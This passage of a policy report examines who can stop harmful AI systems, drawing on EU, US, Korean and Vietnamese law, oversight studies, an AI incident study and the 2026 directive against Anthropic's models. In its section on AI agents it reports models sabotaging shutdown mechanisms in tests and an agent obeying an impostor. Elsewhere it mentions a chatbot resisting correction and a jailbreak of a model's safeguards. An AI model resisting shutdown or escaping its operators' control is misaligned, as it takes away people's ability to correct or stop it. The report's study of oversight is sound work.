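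Box-ticking would undermine both purposes. If staff choose whichever answers produce a low score, they won't reconsider the design, and the records will mislead anyone who tries to learn from them. The World Privacy Forum (2024) points out that Canada's process relies on self-assessment. Selbst cites a 2021 newspaper report that, according to the privacy commissioner, Canada's defence department had skirted the federal rules on using AI. These are reasons for doubt, but they don't show how often departments give false answers. To find out, an auditor would have to check a sample of published assessments against the systems they describe.

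New York's experience supports Selbst's pessimism about incentives but casts doubt on his optimism about records. Eighteen reports from 391 employers would be a poor basis for policy even if every one were accurate. Employers with good ratios have more reason to publish, so averaging the published ratios could make the city's hiring software look fairer than it is. Legislators can still learn from New York that employers should not decide for themselves whether the law applies, but that lesson comes almost entirely from outside researchers and state auditors rather than from the documents the law produced.

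Canada offers better evidence for policy learning, although Selbst was writing about companies and thinks public agencies need a separate analysis. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions and 34 on mitigation, compared with 65 and 41 now. Consultation was worth 2 of 46 mitigation points and is now worth 10 of 77. The government reviews the Directive regularly, and its third review identified weaknesses in peer review, periodic review and the reasons for automation. The government might have discovered these by talking to departments rather than reading their assessments, but the duty to assess gave both sides something specific to discuss.

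Even a ticked box can have some value if a named person is responsible for it. Suppose a city official had to state whether the supplier's fee depended on the money withheld, and wrongly wrote that it did not. A court or an ombudsman could then pursue the false statement. Such a question is harder to evade than a request to describe the system's purpose, and the answer is easier to check against the contract.

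Whether assessments change designs is still an open question, and Canada could help answer it with little extra work. Departments are supposed to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, but they have to publish only the final version. If they published both, researchers could see which risks a department found early and what it did about them. They could also see whether a score fell because the department stopped collecting sensitive data, which would be a sign of real reflection, or only because it found one more mitigation point.

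## Who has the authority to stop a system

An assessment can show that a system is harming people but give no one the power to turn it off. If a city official reports that benefits software is causing evictions, someone else may have to act on her report. Stopping the software could also mean several different things.

### Five kinds of stop

| Kind | What happens | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Override | A person replaces the system's output in one case | The system keeps deciding everyone else's case |
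| Suspension | The operator stops using the system for a time | The software and the contract, ready for a restart |
| Withdrawal from the market | The supplier stops offering the system | Copies that customers already have, unless a regulator also orders a recall |
| Deletion | The developer destroys the model, and sometimes the data it learned from | The developer's ability to build another |
| Permanent abandonment | The operator gives up automating the decision | The decisions the system has already made |

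One person rarely has all five powers. A caseworker might be able to restore one tenant's payments, while only the benefits director can suspend the screening and only a regulator can make the supplier withdraw the product. Developers seldom delete a working model unless a government orders them to. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built from its users' pictures.

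None of the five reverses earlier decisions. For example, a tenant who lost her flat in February because of a city's software does not get it back when the city stops using the software in April.

When an agency promises that humans are in control, it is easy to confuse the power to override individual results with the power to suspend the system. Staff who can override results may have no way to suspend the system, and an agency that can suspend it may still forbid staff to correct individual mistakes.

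### Perez's four dimensions

In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) argues that a kill switch is only one part of a working arrangement for stopping a system. Perez divides such arrangements into four dimensions. Technical affordances cover how someone can physically interrupt the system, how quickly, and with what side effects. Interruption authority covers who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection. Epistemic triggers are the evidence that justifies a stop. Epistemic standing concerns whose knowledge counts when people start, confirm or contest a stop.

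His simplest case is an escalator accident at Davis station, near Boston. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of the escalator. He got caught in the steps, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. McCluskey died ten days later.

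The escalator met all four of Perez's conditions: it had a working button, anyone present was allowed to press it, the danger was visible, and recognising it took no expertise. Even so, the riders did not press it. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes. One later incident can't prove that the campaign worked, but it is a reason to tell people they have the authority to stop a system as well as to grant it.

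Stopping other machines is harder. A chemical plant that loses power suddenly may release the gas that the shutdown was meant to contain, so trained operators have to bring it down in a fixed order. Benefit software has a similar problem if the same system flags claims and issues payments. Turning it off would leave every tenant without rent money. Before an emergency, the city would need to build a way to stop the suspensions while the payments continue.

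AI agents, which act through tools such as email accounts and payment systems, add two more difficulties. The developer, the business using the agent and the company hosting it can each stop only part of its activity, and the agent may resist being stopped. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. The tests were artificial, and Perez accepts that they show such sabotage is possible, not that it is common.

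A model's output does nothing until an ordinary program carries it out. Whoever controls that program can revoke a password or close an account, whatever the model produces. An agent can also obey the wrong person. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. A stop therefore has to work without the model's cooperation, and the system has to check that the person ordering it is entitled to do so.

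### Stop provisions in law

Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping AI systems in only seven. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may run again. The forty include national, international and private instruments, so the count does not measure how many countries have such laws. Governments can also stop AI systems under laws written for other purposes, such as consumer protection.

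The EU's AI Act has the most detailed provisions.

| Article | Who acts | What they must or may do | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(e) | Provider | Build high-risk systems so that an overseer can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar | December 2027 (August 2028 for AI in regulated products) |
| 26(5) | Deployer | Suspend a high-risk system, and tell the provider and the regulator, if there is reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed | The same dates |
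| 79 and 81 | National regulator; European Commission | The regulator can order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and can restrict the system itself if the operator does too little; the Commission settles disputes between countries | August 2026 |
| 80 | National regulator | Reclassify a system that its provider wrongly treated as low-risk | August 2026 |
| 82 | National regulator | Require action on a high-risk system that complies with the act but is still dangerous | August 2026 |
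| 83 | National regulator | Restrict or withdraw a system whose provider does not correct missing markings or documents | August 2026 |
| 93(1)(c) | European Commission | Ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it | August 2026 |

The 2026 Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems but not the chapter on regulators' powers. Until December 2027, a national regulator can enforce the act's bans on certain practices, but Articles 80 and 82 depend on a high-risk category that is not yet in force. A welfare agency also has no duty under Article 26(5) to suspend dangerous software before that date.

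Perez complains that the act leaves open who may order a suspension, on what evidence, and on what conditions the system may resume. This is true of Article 14, which requires the provider to build in a stop button but does not specify who must be allowed to use it. The complaint applies less to Article 79, which gives a named authority the power to order a withdrawal. Withdrawal may still be slow, because the operator can have up to 15 working days to comply. Benefit software could therefore keep suspending payments for three weeks after the regulator had found it unlawful.

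Under Article 93, the Commission can only "request" that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but it can fine a provider that refuses.

Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization provides for an "emergency shutdown" of automated services. Perez notes that the shutdown operates only when a government agency asks for it. Article 12 of Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, appears to go further for serious incidents. Developers and providers must fix, suspend or withdraw the system, and the authorities can also demand its suspension or recall.

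In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises how federal agencies are run, issued memorandum M-25-21. It gave agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, which broadly means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal. An agency that does not follow them must safely stop using the system.

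The agency's chief AI officer may also waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB and reconsider it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Some limited pilots are also exempt. The waiver for critical operations is the more worrying one, because an agency that relies heavily on a faulty system can say that its operations would suffer without it. The memorandum also imposes a duty on the agency but gives nobody outside the agency the power to stop the system. Perez finds no American instrument specific to AI that confers such a power.

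A bill in Congress would let the secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, order the largest AI developers to slow, suspend or shut down their models. The developers would have to keep the technical ability to do this. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) announced the bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

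Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the orders would have to be proportionate, starting with steps such as limiting access or disabling one capability. An order could follow, for instance, if a system sabotages an instruction to shut down or its unintended conduct causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would carry out the order on its own servers. It could be fined up to $2 million a day for violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

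Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that officials were very unlikely to be able to use the power in time to stop a cyber intrusion. He also feared that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The first objection is strong for attacks that last minutes, but a dangerous model can remain available for weeks. The second applies to almost any safety standard, and a legislature can answer it by raising the standard.

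Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI by 4 October, when Perez finished his article. Even if the bill passes, it will not help most people in the cases described so far. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and earn at least $500 million a year. Software that screens housing benefit claims would fall far below both thresholds.

### Is a human with a stop button enough?

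Many policies rely on a person who supervises the system and can overrule or stop it. This protects people only if the overseer notices that something is wrong, understands what it is, is free to act, and then acts. Even if each step is fairly reliable, the safeguard as a whole may not be. For example, if a caseworker had an 80% chance (an invented figure) of managing each step once she had managed the previous ones, she would prevent only about 41% of wrongful suspensions (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

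Ben Green reviewed 41 oversight policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies therefore make faulty software look legitimate. He proposes requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt the software.

People are poor at noticing rare failures because their attention fades when they monitor a process that almost never needs them. Even an attentive caseworker can't see a pattern that appears only in the totals. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers more encouraging evidence from real decisions, made while a technical fault caused the Allegheny County child-protection software to display some wrong scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong,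 even though departing from a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records, whereas a caseworker who sees only the word "high-risk" has nothing to check it against.

The evidence on whether overseers understand what they see is also mixed. Researchers have long worried about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine even when it is wrong. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against the idea that people defer especially to machines, but they can still defer too much to both algorithms and human experts.

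Gaudeul and colleagues, a European Commission research team, tested how about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy oversaw hiring and lending recommendations. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports that the participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. The screeners in Allegheny could detect a score that did not fit the family they were assessing, but discrimination is much harder to detect from one application because each refusal may look reasonable by itself.

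Lawmakers have the most influence over the overseer's freedom to act. Article 26 of the AI Act will require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A caseworker with sixty files a day and a savings target may have formal authority but be unable to use it in practice. If she also takes the blame for whatever she approves, she becomes what the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, borrowing a phrase from Elish and Hwang, call a "liability sponge", someone the agency can hold responsible although she never controlled the system.

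Pilots' behaviour shows that the last step can fail even when the others succeed. Airlines train pilots to abandon a landing, or "go around", if the approach is unstable, which usually means that the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly aligned. The pilot can see the instruments, knows the rule and is in command. Yet only about 3% of unstable approaches end in the required go-around, according to a Flight Safety Foundation study that Perez cites. This figure measures how often pilots follow the rule rather than how often they make a dangerous mistake, since in some of the other 97% of cases they may have reasonably judged that the aircraft could land safely. Even so, a tired caseworker seems unlikely to be more willing than a pilot to interrupt normal work.

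Overseers catch some errors, particularly when they have their own information about the case, so there is good reason to give staff an override. But the override is a poor justification for using faulty software.

### Australia's aged-care tool

Since November 2025, older Australians who want government-funded care at home have had to be assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool. A human assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, and an algorithm uses them to set the funding level. The assessor cannot change the result, even when she thinks it is clinically wrong.

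Australia's aged care assessment tool assigns people to one of eight funding levels, worth between about A$10,700 and A$78,100 a year. An error of one level can cost a person A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, according to the Hindustan Times commentary *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. The commentary says the government wanted consistent results for thousands of people, so it removed the power to override the tool, against expert advice. Lynda Henderson, who had helped design the assessment, said she felt "fury" at what it had become.

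Consistency matters. If assessors could change any result, two people with the same needs might get different funding because one had a more generous assessor. Overrides can also let in assessors' prejudices. But an algorithm treats people alike only in the respects its questions measure. MND Australia, a charity for people with motor neurone disease, wants assessors to be able to override clearly wrong results because the disease can progress quickly. If the questions record how well someone walks today but not how soon they will need a wheelchair, the algorithm will consistently give people like them too little.

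The case for leaving everything to the algorithm is weaker without good evidence that its levels match people's needs. The commentary in Hindustan Times found no public evidence that anyone had tested whether the assessments predict which services people need or how well people fare with them. Instead, experts had estimated how much support each set of answers implied. The questionnaire also combines 11 clinical instruments, each with its own errors.

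Applicants could ask the health department to review a decision, and 834 had done so by about July, iTnews reported. As with South Africa's appeals, that total is little evidence of how often the algorithm was wrong. An override would have produced better information. If assessors had to record a reason each time they changed a level, the department could see which results they changed most often and whether some assessors were much more generous than others. The government removed the override to protect consistency, but in doing so it lost one of the best ways to find out whether the algorithm was accurate.

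The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool, long waits and higher prices among several features of the programme that too often speed up people's decline. It does not estimate how much of the decline the tool causes.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published the results of his investigation on 26 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he said many of the algorithm's outcomes were inappropriate and a reasonable person would lack confidence in the system's fairness. He also found that the department did not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. One of his ten recommendations was to change the law so that assessors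 could override the algorithm.

In July the government announced a weaker measure, a procedure for assessors to refer mistaken results to the department. UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports that Anderson doubted this would be enough. EconoTimes reports that a review route for exceptional circumstances, apparently the same procedure, should open in January 2027. Ministers have also promised an independent review of the assessments in the first half of 2027. Referrals may correct some serious errors, but the assessor still has to persuade an official who has not met the applicant.

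By about July, the Senate had passed a bill requiring the tool to support rather than replace assessors' professional judgement, but the lower house had not. In late November, a Senate committee again recommended letting clinicians override the algorithms, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* adds that the committee wanted the law changed immediately. Assessors therefore seem to have gone more than a year without an override.

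Much of the public argument has been about this power to correct individual results. An override would help applicants whose assessors notice a mistake and are willing to act, but the algorithm would keep setting everyone else's funding. An ombudsman can investigate and make recommendations but can't order the department to suspend the tool. Parliament, a court or the government that chose the tool could stop it.

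### Who should hold the power?

The operator can usually act fastest, because it controls the software and receives the first complaints. OpenAI started replacing its sycophantic GPT‑4o update within days. But the operator may have the most to lose from a stop, and it can decide alone what the problem was.

In January 2026, Indiana's social services agency began using an assessment called interRAI to decide who qualifies for Medicaid waivers, which pay for disabled people to receive care at home instead of in an institution. Denials soon surged. Indiana Capital Chronicle's *Indiana reviews Medicaid waiver assessments amid scrutiny of new tool* (2026) reports that the agency quietly paused decisions awaiting review on 31 August and resumed them five weeks later. The agency blamed inconsistent work by case managers and said it remained "fully confident" in the tool.

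The pause did some good. The agency ordered new assessments for people with pending denials, which specially trained staff will help carry out. The agency may also be right about the cause. It had previously approved nearly everyone and thought the correct rate was closer to 90%, so it expected some increase in denials. But the Arc of Indiana, a disability-rights group, learned of the pause only after it filed a public records request on 30 September, and the group is still asking how the agency turns assessment answers into decisions. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether retraining case managers will fix the problem. An operator should keep the power to suspend its own system, but it should have to announce any suspension and publish its findings before restarting the system.

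A regulator has no stake in the software's savings, but it may lack the staff or information to act. New York City's hiring-software regulator missed most of the potential violations that state auditors found. Older safety laws give regulators different degrees of power. If a US workplace inspector finds an imminent danger, the labor secretary has to ask a court to close the plant. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when going to court is impracticable. The EU's Seveso Directive on industrial accidents requires governments to prohibit a plant from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

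The temporary order seems the best model for welfare software. A regulator could prevent further suspensions at once, but would have to produce evidence by the deadline or let the system resume. A temporary order would also limit the damage from a mistaken or politically motivated stop, which is a real possibility. In June 2026 the US government used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone for more than two weeks. The government cited a way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic disputed the danger, and outsiders could not properly judge who was right.

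Courts can bind both the government and the supplier, and they have to give reasons. But they are slow, as the long case over South Africa's grant checks shows. Perez thinks courts and agencies work best once harm is visible and widespread. They are weaker against small harms that add up and against disasters that unfold in hours. A court can partly make up for its slowness by ordering a temporary halt before the full hearing, if the claimants can show early that the harm is serious. To do that, they need a lawyer and some evidence, which people who have just lost an income often don't have.

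Front-line staff see individual mistakes sooner than a regulator or judge does. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown on safety grounds and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. A benefits office could similarly let any caseworker recommend that the city suspend the screening, and require a named manager to suspend it or explain in writing why not. A written refusal would give an ombudsman or a court something to examine later. It would also protect a caseworker from taking the blame for a system she had tried to stop.

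Affected people have the strongest reason to stop a harmful system but usually the least power to do so. An escalator's stop button gives everyone that power, which is reasonable because the danger is obvious and stopping is generally safe. Even so, a prankster can injure riders by pressing it. Perez also imagines a connected oven overheating while the only person at home is a child without an account. The child needs a physical switch that works regardless of the software's permissions.

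A single claimant should not be able to shut down a benefits system on which thousands of others depend. Under Article 85 of the AI Act she can complain to the regulator, but the complaint does not stop anything by itself. The city could instead let her put the decision in her own case on hold, so that her payments continued until a caseworker had read the file and heard from her. Some ineligible people would use the hold to get a few more weeks of benefit, and the city would have to accept that cost or set a short deadline for its own review. It would also have to send her a letter she could understand, telling her about the hold before it stopped the money.

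## How harmful systems have been stopped in practice

Perez also studied how often anyone stops an AI system that is causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, the collection of news reports that Rao and colleagues compared with developers' lists of risks. In about four out of five incidents, nothing stopped the system.

### Perez's incident study

The May 2026 copy of the database held 1,480 incidents, the earliest from 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions and studied the other 1,400. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded every incident without seeing each other's answers. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system and, if nothing had, what could have. Perez settled their disagreements using rules he wrote after reviewing a sample of 200 incidents, and decided some of the hard cases himself. He excluded 187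 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child, then went back to its patrol once the path was clear. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez does not count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as stopping the system.

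Something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A private organisation | 76 | Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016, after it posted racist messages |
| An agency or executive | 58 | The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, after two fatal crashes |
| A court | 41 | A Brazilian court halted face recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022 |
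| An infrastructure provider | 34 | A platform or cloud host cuts the system off |
| A built-in technical means | 32 | An automatic cut-off works in real time |

Built-in technical means, the closest thing to a kill switch, were the least common, at 13% of stops. This share is a poor measure of how useful they are. A cut-off that works before anyone gets hurt seldom makes the news, so the database probably misses many such cases.

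What should count as a stop is also not always clear. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Perez counts this as a stop, but not the mall's withdrawal of its robots. He also credits a court with stopping Australia's Robodebt scheme, although the government had already stopped raising debts by the disputed method. These doubts affect individual incidents more than the overall result. Perez reports that deciding the contested cases the other way would raise the share without a stop to about 86%.

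### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez found no incident in which stopping the system would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had both the means and the power to stop the system but did not use them. In another 506, nobody had the legal or institutional authority to stop it, and in the remaining 126, the technology to do so was missing.

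Perez's main example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts have used in bail and sentencing decisions to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial disparities, but according to Perez no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw it. The example is debatable because the Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS in 2016 and allowed judges to keep using it, with some cautions. The court seems to have had the power to stop its use and declined to do so. If the 506 include many such cases, the figure overstates how often authority was missing.

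The balance reverses for physical harms and for agentic systems. Perez defines agentic systems as ones that pursue an objective over several steps and act on the world with little supervision. A self-driving car is agentic by this definition, but automatic emergency braking is not. The table sorts the same 632 incidents twice, once by type of harm and once by how independently the system acts.

| | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
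|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic systems | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The likely reason is speed. A biased risk score does its damage over months, and the operator can switch the software off at any time, so the difficulty is deciding who can order the operator to do it. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras had not distinguished from the bright sky. No official could have intervened in time, so the car itself needed to detect the trailer, and it didn't have the technology to do so.

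The figures for agentic systems are a weak guide to AI agents that send emails and make payments, because only 6 of the 30 agentic systems that lacked the technology were software agents. Another 15 were vehicles and 8 were robots. Some physical harm involved no moving machine, as chatbots and similar systems account for 18 of the 51 physical cases with missing technology, mostly because of self-harm or bad medical advice. Perez did not plan this breakdown in advance, so it needs to be confirmed with other data.

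Agentic systems were stopped 32% of the time, compared with 23% for systems that assist a human decision and 18% for non-agentic ones. Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous machines or because those machines are more dangerous. He found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a San Francisco police officer in 2022. In the other, xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up the same political topic in unrelated answers in 2025, despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

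### How reliable the counts are

The two language models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents. This sounds high, but most incidents had no stop, so two coders could often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.46, which implies that chance alone would produce about 63% agreement. They agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32. Perez recorded the split between authority and technology only after resolving the disagreements, so it has no agreement figure. He also rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five.

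One coding rule affects Perez's results more than the coders' disagreements do. He classed deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as cases of missing authority, because he judged that victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that works across borders. His coding instructions also acknowledge that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance, so another researcher could reasonably have classed many of these cases as missing technology. If all 236 informational cases were reclassified this way, as an extreme test, authority would be missing in 270 of the 632 cases, or 43%, and Perez's main finding would no longer hold. Not all 236 involve deepfakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but deepfakes also appear among the economic and societal harms.

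Gaps in news coverage affect Perez's counts, as they did Rao and colleagues' comparison, and half of his incidents date from 2024 or later. The finding that harmful systems often keep running is much better supported than any exact percentage. The balance between authority and technology depends heavily on which harms one cares about.

### Who pressed for the end

Perez's counts show who ended each incident, but a company or agency that withdraws a system may have been under pressure for months. In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab (2022) looked for the sources of that pressure. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and government documents. They found 61 automated systems that had been paused or cancelled in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, and interviewed 23 people for detailed studies of 12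 of the systems.

Governments dropped 31 of the systems after they were already in use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums adopted in advance, many of them on police face recognition.

Most cancellations had more than one cause, and the average was about 2.4 per system. Doubts inside government about whether the system worked contributed to 31 cancellations, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Government concerns about privacy, fairness or discrimination contributed to 13, and critical reviews by official bodies to 12. Political intervention, procurement problems and other causes were less common.

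Agencies cited poor performance more than twice as often as unfairness or loss of privacy, possibly because performance is easier to test, or because an agency would rather admit that it bought a bad product than that it discriminated against people who could sue. Campaigners who think a system is unjust may therefore benefit from checking whether it works.

Systems already in use seem to need stronger outside pressure before they are cancelled. Of the 31 cancelled after they were in use, 18 ended after a government review or legal challenge, and 17 had received critical media coverage. But Redden and colleagues studied only cancelled systems, so they can't show that protest or press coverage makes cancellation more likely. Systems that survived may have attracted just as much criticism.

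*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) gives timelines of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, 16 of them outside the United States. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using the other 16. The researchers deliberately chose varied cases with plenty of public documents, so these figures can't be used to estimate how often such campaigns succeed.

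The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. People discover the harm, gather evidence about its cause and spread the word. They then confront the organisation, which decides what to do and may shut the system down. Organisations can block this process by ignoring or discrediting their critics. Campaigners benefit when the public knows about the algorithm and regulators can act.

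In Arkansas, an algorithm called RUGS cut the hours of home care that many disabled people received through Medicaid. One of them wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and return to assessments by people. Nobody in the state could explain why that person's hours had been cut, and officials resisted. Arkansas gave up the algorithm only after three years of work by patients, lawyers and journalists, and a state court ruling. Other organisations abandoned their algorithms within hours of learning of the harm. Jordan was still using Takaful, an algorithm that allocates cash to poor families, when Johnson and colleagues finished their study.

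Both studies rely mainly on what organisations and their critics have said publicly. Johnson and colleagues suspect that shareholders or financial forecasts also sometimes influenced the decision. Even so, the cases suggest that giving an official the power to stop a system is not enough, since in Arkansas the state had that power all along.

### What remains after a system stops

In *The Algorithmic Imprint* (2022), Upol Ehsan and colleagues gave a name to the effects that outlast a system. They studied what happened in 2020 to A-levels, the British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries and universities use to select applicants.

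When the government cancelled exams in summer 2020 because of the pandemic, schools in England graded and ranked their students in each subject. Ofqual, the exam regulator, then used an algorithm to adjust the grades, largely to fit each school's past results. Nearly 40% of the results published on 13 August were lower than the teachers' grades. Students protested, and on 17 August the authorities dropped the algorithm and gave each student the higher of the two grades.

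By then universities had filled some of their most popular courses, and they asked some students who now had the required grades to wait a year. Most students' final results were now the grades their teachers had prepared as one of the algorithm's inputs, expecting Ofqual to adjust them.

Ehsan and colleagues followed the effects in Bangladesh, where they conducted 47 interviews over more than a year. They found lasting effects on exam institutions, relationships and individual students, even though the algorithm was no longer in use. The pandemic makes it hard to say how much of this the algorithm caused, since any method of grading without exams would have treated some students unfairly. But the four days between the results and the reversal clearly changed some students' plans.

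Regulators sometimes order a company to destroy what it built, as the Federal Trade Commission did with Everalbum's face-recognition models. A 2024 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its face-recognition photographs and any models derived from them, and barred it from using the technology in its stores for five years. Perez points out that outsiders can't easily confirm that a model is gone, because someone could have copied it. Both orders rely on the company's own sworn statement that it complied.

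### The June directive against Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to restrict two models. OpenAI paused parts of its own work between July and September of that year.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of the researchers' report.

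Accounts of Friday 12 June differ, though they could both be true. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic says the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, without any detail about the threat. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and also contained no specific details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

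The letter came from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. His department did not publish it or explain its legal basis. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the letter as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. According to Just Security, the most likely authority was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the department privately inform a company that it needs a licence. The department has often used such letters to restrict semiconductor sales to China. Lawfare notes that they take effect at once, without the public comment that normally precedes a new rule.

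The letter's legal basis was open to challenge. According to an essay for Harvard Law Review, the letter covered all foreign nationals, but the rule it cited concerns military intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The letter did not explain which military uses the models would assist. The essay also identifies a possible exemption for widely distributed software. However, the letter also cited a broader power, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

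Few people had a chance to object before the order took effect. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not required to. Anthropic obeyed the order while disputing it in public and negotiating in private, but customers abroad could do nothing. A lawsuit was possible in principle, but export-control law exempts such decisions from much of the usual court review of agency action, and a ruling might have taken longer than the two and a half weeks the suspension lasted.

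Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. It tested other models, including some much weaker ones, and all of them could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. It also says that government researchers who tested the safeguards agreed they were extremely strong. Anthropic was judging its own product, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. But if the Amazon report was the government's only evidence, withdrawing the models did little to keep that capability from attackers, who could have used a different model.

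Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Bove (2026) calls this a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and rapid warnings about serious bypasses.

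The government also obtained a delay without ordering one. Perez reports that OpenAI postponed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although their arrangement was voluntary. An executive order signed earlier in June specified that it did not authorise mandatory approval of new models.

### OpenAI's pauses

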